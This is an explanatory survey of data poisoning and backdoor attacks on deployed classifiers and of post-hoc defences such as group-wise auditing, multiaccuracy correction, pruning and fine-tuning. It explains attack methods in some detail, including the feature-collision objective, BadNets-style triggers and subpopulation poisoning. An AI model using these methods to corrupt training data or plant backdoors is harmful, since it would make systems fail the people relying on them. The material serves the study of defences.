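# Auditing and repairing deployed classifiers after data poisoning, compared with cleaning the data and retraining

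## How data poisoning damages a classifier and where a defender can act

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs of road signs into stop signs and speed limits. To build one, developers collect examples and label each with its correct class. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers on those examples match the labels as closely as possible. Finally, they measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on test examples kept out of training, and deploy the classifier if its accuracy is high enough.

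Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to make the resulting classifier misbehave. The attacker does not need to change the training program, because it minimises error on whatever examples the developers supply, including the attacker's. Adding these examples can be cheap. *SAGE* (2026) cites a result by Carlini and colleagues, who showed that a buyer of expired web domains could have controlled 0.01% (about 40,000 pictures) of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web.

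Few attacks on working systems have been documented. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists a campaign around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam filter. In another case, attackers uploaded near-copies of a ransomware program to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the whole family. Both attacks relied on the systems continuing to learn from new samples after release.

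### What the attacker wants to go wrong

The least targeted form of poisoning, called indiscriminate or availability poisoning, aims to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, illustrate it with a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. The attacker relabels some dog pictures as parrots and some parrot pictures as dogs, which tilts the boundary between the two classes and increases errors on new pictures of both. This may require a large share of wrong labels, according to NIST, and the owner will usually notice because accuracy and the other standard measures drop.

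*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes a narrower attack on a subpopulation, a group of inputs that lie close together by some measure of distance. The attacker wants high "target damage", meaning accuracy lost inside the group, and almost no "collateral damage" outside it. Adding 126 examples to the training data for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, produced an error rate of 74% in one group, while accuracy elsewhere stayed close to that of a clean model. On a dataset of faces, 29 added examples raised the error in one group by 50%. The attacker does not have to tamper with anything once the classifier is in use, because the classifier gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs from the group. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that models which decide each case from nearby training examples, such as k-nearest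 neighbours, are inherently vulnerable to this attack.

An attacker may want to change the prediction for a single input, such as having one photograph of a dog classified as a parrot while every other picture is classified correctly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested this on 100 photographs of planes from CIFAR-10. They tried to get each photograph misclassified as each of the nine other classes, poisoning 1% of the training set and repeating every attempt over eight training runs. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack worked in every run for 58.67% of the 900 combinations of photograph and target class, and in less than 40% of runs for 17.44%. It tends to succeed more easily on inputs whose predicted class keeps changing during clean training. A defender can therefore list the inputs most at risk without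 running an attack, but this requires a clean model, which the owner of a suspect classifier may not have.

A backdoor works on any input that the attacker can mark, but the attacker has to alter both the training data and the input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, pasted a small yellow square, the trigger, onto training pictures of stop signs and labelled those pictures "speed limit". The trained model classified ordinary stop signs correctly and those with the trigger as speed limits. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

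### Wrong labels and clean labels

These goals are separate from the methods used to reach them. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes only the labels, as in the example of the dogs and parrots. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the inputs very slightly and leaves the labels correct. The yellow-square backdoor changes both the picture and its label, and backdoor researchers call such attacks "dirty-label".

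An attacker who controls the labels can achieve most goals easily. To make the classifier label one dog photograph as a parrot, the attacker can insert a few examples of that photograph labeled "parrot". Research on single-input attacks therefore concentrates on the harder case, where someone else assigns the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine its label.

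How a correctly labelled picture can do harm is less obvious. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, set out one method, the feature collision. Most of an image classifier consists of a feature extractor *f*, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a final layer then assigns a class on the basis of those numbers. The attacker takes the target picture *t* (the dog) and an innocent picture *b* from the desired class (a parrot), and searches for a new picture *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

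‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The left-hand term pulls *x* towards the dog in the extractor's feature space, the right-hand term keeps *x* close to the parrot in pixel space, and β sets the balance between them. The result looks like a parrot, so an honest labeller will label it "parrot". Using it as training data trains the final layer to assign the surrounding region of feature space, which includes the dog, to "parrot".

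Cinà and colleagues point out that this attack fails if the victim also trains the extractor, because the features then no longer collide. Gradient matching, which Xu and colleagues used on the planes, works even on models trained from scratch. It alters the poisoned pictures so that the training steps that reduce the error on them also move the target towards the attacker's class.

Rechecking labels will expose a flipped label but not a clean-label example, because its label is correct. Clean-label backdoors tend to need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones, but there is less evidence on how well defences work against them. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defence and found that the vast majority tested only against dirty-label attacks.

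### Why a backdoored model passes its accuracy test

Two figures describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker wants; for an attack on one chosen input, it is the share of training runs in which that input receives the attacker's label. Clean accuracy and attack success rate are averages over different sets of inputs, so both can be high at once. The road-sign models of Gu and colleagues show this for three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note (all figures in per cent):

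| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

A buyer who accepts any model that reaches 87% on held-out pictures would accept all four, and the flower model scores higher than the unpoisoned one. Collecting more test pictures of the same kind would not help, because ordinary road signs do not carry the trigger. The column for speed-limit signs does show a trace of the attack, such as a 12-point loss for the bomb model. But the buyer would need an unpoisoned model for comparison to recognise the loss, and such traces are not guaranteed. When Gu and colleagues planted 90 different single-pixel backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits,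 the error on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points.

Averages also hide damage that involves no trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that with *C* equally common classes, a loss of δ in one class lowers overall accuracy by only δ/*C*. In a task with 100 classes, one class can lose 25 points while overall accuracy falls by 0.25 points, and gains in other classes can cancel even that. Averaging also hides attacks on small subpopulations and can make a defence look better than it is. In one case from the paper, a repair method cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points, yet the worst-hit class lost at least 24 points. Clean accuracy is therefore best measured for each class, or for each group where the owner has group labels.

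### Where a defender can step in

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) and *TimeGuard* (2026) both sort defences into four stages. Before training, a defender can search the data for poisoned examples and remove them. During training, the defender can change the procedure so that a few bad examples have little influence on the result. After training, the defender can measure the model's errors, inspect it for signs of a backdoor, try to reconstruct the trigger, or alter the weights. While the model is in service, a filter can examine each query and its answer. This filter has to be fast because users wait for it, a limit that doesn't apply to checks on the data or the stored model.

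*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides defences more finely, into six families, with model inspection, trigger reconstruction and model sanitisation as separate kinds of work on a trained model. Its main division is between defences applied before and after deployment, so repairing a model before release counts as a training-time defence.

For a defender whose classifier is already in use, the more important distinction is whether a defence needs a full new training run. Cleaning the data doesn't change a model that has already learned from the dirty data, and a robust training method protects only the models trained with it, so both are retraining-based defences. Defences that work on the finished model or on its queries are post-hoc defences. The two groups also differ in the access the defender needs, which ranges from the complete training set to only permission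 to send queries.

"Without retraining" has a strict and a loose sense, and it is not always clear which one a paper uses. In the strict sense, the weights do not change. The owner audits the model on labelled examples, corrects its outputs with an added layer, or filters queries. The poison's effect on the weights remains, so protection lasts only as long as the wrapper around the model works. In the loose sense, the owner changes the weights, but with little data and in a short time. Fine-Pruning, an early method of this kind, removes neurons that clean inputs barely activate and then briefly trains the rest on clean examples. Song and colleagues use the word "repair" only for such changes to the model. Repair can weaken the backdoor itself, which a wrapper cannot do, but the owner then needs to recheck the model's behaviour on every class.

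### Why owners want to leave training alone

Song and colleagues name three obstacles to training a trusted replacement: limited access to the original data, the computation required, and the constraints of deployment. The data may belong to a supplier who will not hand it over, or nobody may have kept it. The service may have to keep answering queries while a replacement is still weeks away, but a defender can put a filter in front of the running model. Systems like Gmail's spam filter also learn continually from what users send, so a new training run on the same stream can take in the same poison unless somebody has found a way to screen it.

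The fullest argument for working on finished models comes from TrojAI, a research programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that many organisations buy models from vendors, download them from open repositories or adapt existing ones to new tasks, so they have little or no view of the data and process behind them. These organisations can still use a test that needs only the model. Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that helped to evaluate the programme's detectors, says that the best models are extremely expensive to train, so people often buy them ready-made, and even those who train their own usually rely on some data from elsewhere.

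IARPA's *TrojAI*, the programme's public description, adds that developers increasingly use vast crowdsourced datasets that are impractical to secure or monitor, and that a backdoor could survive when someone adapts a poisoned model to a new task. Gu and colleagues had already found evidence that a backdoor can survive partial retraining on clean data. They took a backdoored classifier of US road signs, kept its feature-extracting layers, and retrained the remaining layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% when the old trigger was present. A model without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

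IARPA's TrojAI programme began with detecting backdoors, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to removing them. Reese and colleagues write that discarding a valuable model that took great resources to build, after finding a backdoor in it, was "often impractical and undesirable". They report that the removal methods the programme tried can reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean. They call complete removal an unsolved problem.

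Researchers have followed the demand, and nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on the trained model. Another 33% act during training, and less than 5% act before it. Abad and colleagues consider this a misallocation because they think defences are more effective at the earlier stages. A defender who starts with the trained model acts after the attack has succeeded, which they describe as the worst case. This objection is strong for a developer who still controls the data and has not yet trained the model, but weaker for someone who bought the model and never had access to the earlier stages.

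## Auditing a classifier group by group and correcting its outputs

An owner who can query a classifier but cannot retrain it can still measure where it goes wrong and adjust its answers. The owner needs a set of labelled examples, called the audit set, and a list of groups, such as women, people over 60, and women over 60. For each group, the owner compares the classifier's average prediction with the average label. If the two differ by too much, the owner raises or lowers the predictions for the whole group. A small program wrapped around the model applies these corrections.

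The method comes from research on fairness, where a classifier often fails a group because its training data contained few examples of that group. It also applies to poisoned classifiers because it does not depend on how the classifier went wrong. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) explicitly allows for a classifier designed to fail one group while looking accurate overall.

### Multiaccuracy

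Consider a yes-or-no task, such as predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each input *x* has a label *y*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the classifier gives a prediction *p(x)* between 0 and 1. The classifier is multiaccurate, with tolerance ε, if every group *C* on the list satisfies

|E[(p(x) − y) · 1(x ∈ C)]| ≤ ε

Here E is the average over all inputs, and 1(x ∈ C) equals 1 for members of the group and 0 otherwise. The quantity between the bars is the group's error. Non-members add zeros to the average, so the same mistake adds less to the error of a small group than to that of a large one. If a group makes up a share *s* of the data, its average prediction can be off by as much as ε/*s*. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.02 for a group that makes up 50% of the data and 0.20 for one that makes up 5%.

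The condition applies only to averages. If 30% of a group earn more than $50,000, a classifier that predicts 0.30 for every member satisfies the condition without distinguishing between members.

### The correction loop

Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, give a simple procedure for making a classifier multiaccurate on an audit set:

1. Compute the error of every listed group.
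2. If no error is larger than ε in either direction, stop.
3. Otherwise, pick a group whose error is too large. Subtract ε from the prediction for every member if the predictions are too high on average, or add ε if they are too low.
4. Set any prediction below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, then return to step 1.

The result is a list of shifts. For each query, the wrapper gets the model's prediction, determines which groups the input belongs to, and applies the shifts in the order the loop made them. It therefore needs the group membership of every query, not only of the audit examples.

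Groups can overlap, so correcting one may push another out of tolerance, and it is not obvious that the loop ever ends. The proof that it does relies on the mean squared error, the average of (p − y)² over the audit set. Suppose the predictions for group *C* are too high, so the loop subtracts ε from each of them. The squared error of one member changes from (p − y)² to (p − y − ε)², a fall of 2ε(p − y) − ε². Averaged over the whole audit set, this gives

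fall in mean squared error = 2ε · (error of C) − ε² · (share of C)

The error of *C* is larger than ε, since otherwise the loop would have skipped the group, and the share of *C* is at most 1, so the fall is at least 2ε² − ε² = ε². The same argument works with the signs reversed when the predictions are too low. Step 4 can only help, because moving a prediction from outside the range to its nearest end brings it closer to both possible labels.

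The mean squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0. If every step lowers it by at least ε², there are at most 1/ε² steps, or 10,000 for ε = 0.01. Each step is simple arithmetic on stored predictions, so the loop needs no further training.

### A worked example

Suppose a group makes up 20% of the data, and 30% of its members have the label 1. An attacker changes 20% of the group's 0 labels to 1. This alters 14% of the group's labels (20% of 70%), but only 2.8% of all labels, and raises the group's rate of 1 labels from 0.30 to 0.44. A classifier that fits these labels predicts 0.44 on average for the group.

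The owner now runs the loop with ε = 0.01 and a clean audit set. The group's error is 0.20 × (0.44 − 0.30) = 0.028, nearly three times the tolerance. Each step lowers every prediction in the group by 0.01 and the group's error by 0.002, as long as no prediction reaches 0. After nine steps the error is 0.010 and the loop stops. The average prediction is then 0.35, and the remaining gap of 0.05 is ε/*s*, the largest gap allowed under the definition. With ε = 0.002, the loop would take 65 steps and bring the average to 0.31.

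If the owner audits with the poisoned data instead, the group's average label is 0.44, the same as its average prediction. The group's measured error is therefore zero, and the loop changes nothing.

Even with a clean audit set, the loop does not undo the damage inside the group, because it lowers every member's prediction by the same 0.09 and so keeps them in the same order. Suppose the poisoned classifier gives 0.65 to a person whose true label is 0 and 0.55 to one whose true label is 1. After the correction, the predictions are 0.56 and 0.46. If the service answers yes above 0.5, it is still wrong about the first person and now also wrong about the second.

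### Letting an algorithm look for the groups

A fixed list of groups helps only if it includes those on which the classifier makes large errors. Kim and colleagues instead used a learning algorithm, the auditor, to search for such groups. Their procedure, Multiaccuracy Boost, needs only a labelled audit set and the classifier's predictions on it.

The procedure first splits the inputs into those with predictions above 0.5 and those with predictions at or below it. In each round, it trains the auditor to estimate the error p(x) − y from the features of x, once on all inputs and once on each part. The auditor's estimate, h(x), lies between −1 and 1 and is positive where the predictions seem too high. If the match between h(x) and the actual errors exceeds the tolerance, the procedure multiplies the predictions by e^(−ηh(x)), where η sets the step size. Predictions with larger estimated errors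 therefore change more, which can correct some of the ordering that a uniform shift leaves wrong. The rounds continue, in theory with fresh audit data each time, until the auditor finds nothing above the tolerance.

Splitting each group by prediction matters for poisoning because an attacker can flip labels in both directions. If half the labels in a group are 1 and half are 0, a classifier could predict 0 for every member labeled 1 and 1 for the rest. Every prediction would be wrong, but the group would pass a simple audit because the average prediction and average label are both 0.5. Auditing only the members with a prediction of 0 would expose the error, because they all have the label 1.

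Kim and colleagues proved that the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to 1/ε². They also proved what they call a "do-no-harm" property. If the auditor checks a group with share *s*, and the tolerance is at most β*s*, then

error rate after correction ≤ 3 × (error rate before) + 4β

This bound is loose. If a group makes up 20% of the population and ε = 0.01, then β is 0.05, and the bound allows the group's error rate to rise from 2% to 26%. Kim and colleagues describe the bound as very pessimistic and expect no increase in practice.

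Their experiments show large gains for the worst-served groups and some harm to others. None of them involved poisoned data. In the main one, they trained a classifier of men's and women's faces on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, then audited it on two other collections. The first, LFW+a, had a similar mix of people to the training data. The second, PPB, was more balanced but supplied only 855 pictures for the audit. The auditor did not receive anyone's race or skin colour. As a comparison, Kim and colleagues also retrained the last two layers of the network on the audit set, which requires access to the weights. The error rates, in per cent, were:

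| Collection and group | Original classifier | Corrected outputs | Last two layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| LFW+a, Black women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| LFW+a, men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| PPB, dark-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| PPB, men | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| PPB, everyone | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Correcting the outputs cut the error for dark-skinned women by more than two thirds, but it raised the error for men in both collections, so an owner should recheck the groups that were doing well. On PPB, retraining two layers worked better for every group in the table. But when Kim and colleagues used a smaller audit set, the advantage shifted towards correcting the outputs, which needs less data.

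A test on census records gave a similar result with tabular data. The original network, trained on data from 27,145 people, misclassified 19.3% of incomes. An audit using data from 3,017 other people, with a small decision tree as the auditor, reduced the error rate to 14.7%. Training a separate network for each group on the same audit data gave an error rate of 19.7%.

The auditor's success depends on the features it is given. In the face experiments, these were a compressed description of each picture, produced by a separate network trained without labels. After correction, the error for dark-skinned women on PPB was 12.5% with these features, and 13.6% or 17.0% with the classifier's own internal features, depending on the layer. Kim and colleagues suggest that a network trained to tell men from women may discard details, such as skin colour, that help to identify the group. An owner who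 suspects poisoning has another reason to prefer independent features, because the poison may have shaped the classifier's internal ones.

The owner can also use the auditor for diagnosis, by looking at the inputs to which it assigns the largest errors. In the first round on PPB, the top three pictures were all of women. In the second, they were all of dark-skinned women, a group that nobody had specified to the auditor. After a suspected attack, the owner could use such a list to decide which training examples to inspect first. But a simple auditor finds only simple patterns, and a classifier passes the audit if its errors follow a rule that the auditor cannot learn from a small audit set.

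### Auditing with the poisoned data

An owner may have only the data that trained the model, with no clean examples. In the worked example, that data was useless for the corrupted group. Hu and colleagues showed that the owner can still use it to protect the other groups.

Other groups need protection because poisoning one group can change predictions for the rest. Hu and colleagues give an extreme case, a training procedure that can choose only between "always 0" and "always 1" and picks whichever fits more labels. If the data is split almost evenly, changing a few labels in one group can reverse the prediction for everyone. Ordinary classifiers are less extreme, but they share weights across groups, so wrong labels in one group can still distort predictions in another.

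Multigroup robustness is the property that damage to a group is limited by the corruption inside that group. Let *S* be the original dataset with *n* examples and *S′* the corrupted one with *m* examples, and let *p* and *p′* be the classifiers that a training procedure produces from them. The procedure is multigroup robust if, with high probability, every listed group *C* satisfies

|E[(p(x) − p′(x)) · 1(x ∈ C)]| ≤ L + D + slack

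where *L* is the difference between the numbers of 1 labels that *C* has in the two datasets, divided by *n*, and *D* is the number of inputs that the attacker added to *C* or removed from it, also divided by *n*. The slack is a small constant. In the worked example, *D* is zero and *L* is 0.028 for the corrupted group, which allows its average prediction to move by 0.028/0.20 = 0.14. This is exactly the rise from 0.30 to 0.44. For a group that the attacker did not touch, *L* and *D* are both zero, so only the slack remains.

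The correction loop has this property when it audits with the full training set, even if that set is poisoned. After the loop, the average prediction in every listed group closely matches the average label in the data. If the attacker left a group alone, its labels are the same in both datasets, so the average predictions of *p* and *p′* in that group must be close to each other. Suppose the attack on the first group also raised the average prediction from 0.25 to 0.30 for a second, untouched group that makes up 30% of the data. The second group's error is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. Because its labels are intact, the loop detects the error and takes two steps to bring the average prediction down to 0.28.

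The theorem of Hu and colleagues extends this argument from the training examples to new inputs. It puts the slack at (3 + m/n)ε, which is 4ε when the attacker only changes labels. To hold with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of examples of at least

n ≥ [ln |P| + (1/ε² + 1) · ln(2|𝒞|) + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²)

where |P| is the number of different classifiers that the original training procedure could produce and |𝒞| is the number of groups on the list.

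With ten groups and ε = 0.01, the middle term alone requires about 150 million examples. With ε = 0.05, it requires about 240,000, but the slack is then 0.20, which allows the average prediction in a group that makes up 20% of the data to move anywhere between 0 and 1. The theorem explains why the method works, but it does not certify a classifier trained on a dataset of ordinary size. On the training examples themselves, the slack is just 2ε when the attacker changes only labels, and there is no minimum number of examples.

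Hu and colleagues also show that, for a sample of similar size, the correction raises mean squared error on new inputs by at most 2ε, or 0.02 for ε = 0.01. This bound applies to the distribution that supplied the audit examples, so if those examples are poisoned, it gives little information about accuracy on clean data.

Another theorem shows that no useful procedure can be multigroup robust without being multiaccurate. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same classifier is perfectly robust, so Hu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the overall average prediction to match the overall average label. If 30% of a group's labels are 1 and every label in the dataset is changed to 0, a procedure that meets this requirement will predict about 0 for everyone. The change affects 30% of the group's labels, so robustness implies that the group's average prediction under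 the original labels was at most about 0.30. Changing every label to 1 instead alters 70% of the group's labels and leads to predictions of about 1, so the original average was also at least about 0.30. The group's average prediction must therefore be about the same as its average label, as multiaccuracy requires.

The most important condition for a classifier already in use is that the guarantee against an attacker who tampers with individual examples covers only the dataset used for the correction. If the owner no longer has the training data and audits with new examples, the corrected classifier is still accurate on average in each listed group, as measured on those examples, but it has no guarantee against whatever the attacker did to the original data.

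### Tests on census data

Hu and colleagues tested the loop on census records of 20,667 people in Louisiana, with the task of predicting whether each earned more than $50,000. They attacked the data of White men and measured the effect on other groups. In the first attack, they changed a share of White men's 0 labels to 1, trained a classifier on the result, and ran the loop on the same poisoned data. The published version of *Multigroup Robustness* gives the error for White women under logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The table shows this error multiplied by 100:

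| Method | No labels changed | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| With suspicious labels corrected before training | −0.17 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 1.04 | 1.62 |
| Robust logistic regression | 8.06 | 7.94 | 7.93 | 7.91 | 7.89 |
| With the multiaccuracy loop | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

With the loop, the error hardly changed. White women make up roughly 35% of the records, so an error of 1.14 in the table means that their average prediction was about three percentage points too high, compared with less than one point with the loop. The damage was modest even when the attacker changed 70% of the 0 labels of White men. A loop with ε = 0.01 would have left it uncorrected in all but the last two columns, so an owner who wants this protection needs a tighter tolerance.

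Checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Among White women, the accuracy of undefended logistic regression rose from 73% to 77% as the attack grew, while its predictions became more biased. The loop lowered accuracy by at most one point. The robust version of logistic regression, which limits the influence of outliers, had the highest accuracy on unpoisoned data, at 76%, but by far the largest group error. Correcting suspicious labels by comparing them with those of neighbouring examples helped against small attacks, but under the largest attack it left White women worse off than no defence.

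The second attack resembled a real subpopulation attack more closely. Hu and colleagues sorted spare records into clusters and, in the clusters that contained White women, changed the White men's 0 labels to 1. They then added up to eight copies of each altered record to the training data. The error for White women rose from 0.15 to 1.19 with ordinary logistic regression but stayed at 0.22 with the loop.

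A two-layer neural network showed the same pattern under both attacks. The attacks did little harm to decision trees and XGBoost, which combines many trees, even without the loop. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the trees' ability to split the data by race and sex, which keeps wrong labels in one group from affecting another. The loop is therefore most useful for models that cannot separate the groups as cleanly. All these results are for yes-or-no tasks, and Hu and colleagues leave classifiers with more than two classes to future work.

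### Attacks on groups that nobody listed

An attacker can choose a group that is not on the owner's list. Jagielski and colleagues damaged a classifier's performance on one group of CIFAR-10 pictures by adding 126 poisoned examples to the training set. Their attacker cannot see the training data or the model's weights, but can train a similar model on a separate dataset of the same kind. The attacker picks a group, copies some of its members, gives all the copies the same wrong label, and adds them to the training set.

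Jagielski and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the group to attack. One uses known attributes, such as race, age or education. The other runs the attacker's data through a trained network and divides it into 100 clusters by the network's internal features. The clusters were usually easier to damage. On census data, with two poisoned examples for each member of the group, the five worst-hit attribute groups lost an average of 19.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the five worst-hit clusters lost 36.7. On faces, the losses were 19.2 and 33.5 points. An audit by race, age and sex can catch the weaker attacks on attribute groups but may miss the stronger attacks on clusters.

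The attack did the most damage to a large network trained on CIFAR-10. With one poisoned example per cluster member, the error rate rose by an average of 61.6 percentage points in the five worst-hit clusters, and by 73.8 points in the worst one. The 74% figure comes from that last result, so it is the error added by the attack, and the final error rate may have been higher.

An owner can respond by clustering the audit set and adding the clusters to the list, but it is difficult to choose which features to cluster on. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the clusters with a different type of network from the victim's, the loss in the five worst-hit clusters dropped to about 16 points. This suggests that the most vulnerable groups depend on how the victim network represents its inputs, which is a reason to use the suspect model's own features. The face experiments of Kim and colleagues favoured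 independent features. Auditing both sets of clusters adds little computation.

Knowing which groups are easy to attack would help an owner draw up the list of groups to audit. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) measured how easy groups were to attack in linear classifiers by counting the poisoned examples needed to make a model misclassify half of a group. They also compared the clean model with one that misclassifies the group but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible. The smaller the difference in fit between the two, the easier the group was to attack. Describing groups in words was a poor guide to their vulnerability. They found some meaningful properties related to vulnerability in selected census groups, but these were hard to generalise.

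*Spattack* (2025) applied subgroup poisoning to recommender systems that learn from many users' devices, and was effective against its target group even when only 0.1% of users were malicious. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes an attack meant to widen the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The attack uses a simplified classifier to calculate which group should receive the poisoned examples. For defenders, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) stress in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that methods for correcting bias depend on defining the subgroups carefully.

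Theory also gives a reason to build a clean audit set. Jagielski and colleagues prove that models which decide locally are inherently vulnerable. If the data consists of *k* separate groups, an attacker who adds at most *n*/*k* examples to a dataset of *n* can change such a model's output more often than not. The proof covers only defences that work without human input. They suggest a diverse and carefully annotated validation set as a possible way around it, but the owner must also know which groups an attacker might choose.

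### Small groups and hidden triggers

The audit can miss errors in a very small group even if the group is listed. A group's error cannot exceed its share of the data, so with ε = 0.01 the loop never corrects a group that makes up less than 1% of the data, however wrong the predictions are. Larger groups can be missed too. Suppose the data is divided into 100 equal clusters, and an attack on a yes-or-no classifier makes 74% of the answers in one cluster wrong, all in the same direction. The cluster's error would be 0.0074, which is within the tolerance. A smaller ε would expose the attack but require a larger audit set, because 1,000 audit examples would include only about ten from that cluster, too few to tell a moderate attack from chance.

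Xu and colleagues point out that attacks on a single input, the smallest possible target, leave no trace in the overall distribution of inputs and labels, so no group average will reveal them. They recommend individual protection for the inputs most at risk.

Backdoors raise a similar problem, because *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes the inputs that carry a trigger as a group that the attacker invented. Suppose 0.5% of the audit examples carry a trigger. A prediction can differ from its label by at most 1, so these examples can change any group's error by at most 0.005, half the tolerance, even if "inputs with the trigger" is one of the listed groups.

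Lowering the tolerance does not help detect the backdoor either. A clean audit set contains no triggered inputs, so the backdoor does not affect any measured error. In a poisoned audit set, the triggered examples carry the attacker's label, which the backdoored classifier also predicts, so the audit counts those predictions as correct. A group audit can detect a backdoor only if the audit set includes triggered inputs with their correct labels. To produce those, the owner has to know what the trigger looks like.

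## Repairing the weights with a small clean dataset

An owner with access to a model's weights can try to remove a backdoor by changing them, using a clean dataset much too small to train a replacement. In experiments on CIFAR-10, this set is typically 1% to 5% of the training data, or 500 to 2,500 images. Most repair methods do not require the owner to know the trigger, so the owner can also use them as a precaution when a backdoor is only suspected.

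### Pruning

A neural network consists of many units, or neurons, that each output a number, called an activation, for every input. A backdoor depends on units that respond to the trigger. Clean inputs do not contain the trigger, so these units may stay nearly inactive on them. Fine-Pruning uses this inactivity to choose which units to delete.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, looked for such units in a malware classifier whose trigger they knew. They defined a neuron's sensitivity as

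(loss on triggered inputs) − (loss on triggered inputs after deleting the neuron)

where the loss measures how far the predictions are from the true labels. A large value means that deleting the neuron weakens the backdoor. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger to malware shifted the activations of the most sensitive neurons, and the shift grew from layer to layer. In a clean model they barely changed.

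An owner who does not know the trigger cannot calculate this sensitivity and must rely on an indirect sign, such as inactivity. But a trigger may also act through units that handle ordinary inputs, and deleting those damages the classifier. Later methods use other signs. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes units with abnormal sensitivity. CLP needs no data, because it removes the channels whose output can change most when their input changes slightly.

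### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning continues training the existing weights on the clean set, in the hope of overwriting the response to the trigger. But a backdoored model already classifies clean inputs correctly, so its error on them is small, and so are the updates. The clean set also contains no triggered inputs with correct labels.

The results of fine-tuning on a small clean dataset vary greatly from one attack to another. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers on about 5% of the training data. This cut the success rate of BadNets, the pasted-patch attack of Gu and colleagues, from 88.9% to 8.4%, but the success rate of Trojan, another patch attack, only fell from 100% to 99.9%.

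In attention distillation, the owner fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned model to serve as a "teacher", then trains the original to reproduce the teacher's internal activations on clean inputs. A teacher that still has the backdoor can pass it on, and the Trojan attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time after this repair.

Other methods push the model further from its starting point. Reese and colleagues describe one called selective amnesia, developed during the TrojAI programme. The owner first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels, so that it loses both its ordinary task and the backdoor. Training with correct labels then restores the task. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, instead trained a model to make its internal representation as different as possible from that of a frozen copy, while keeping its accuracy on clean data. This repaired the model after every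 poisoning attack they tested, using 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and lowered accuracy by at most 2%.

Lukas and Kerschbaum also found that an attacker who adds more poisoned examples makes the backdoor harder to repair but easier to detect. An attacker who controls the weights directly can largely avoid this trade-off. Repair is therefore less dependable for a model bought from an untrusted vendor than for one the owner trained on contaminated data.

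### Adversarial repair

Adversarial repair supplies the examples that fine-tuning lacks. The owner searches for a small change to the input that acts like a trigger, trains the model to ignore it, and repeats the process. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the objective as a sum of two terms:

min over θ of { E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)] + max over δ ∈ S of E′[ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y)] }

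θ is the weights, f(x; θ) is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the loss. E is the average over the clean set, and E′ is the average over clean examples outside the attacker's target class. δ is the change to the input, and S is the set of changes the owner allows. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 25 on a scale from 0 to 255.

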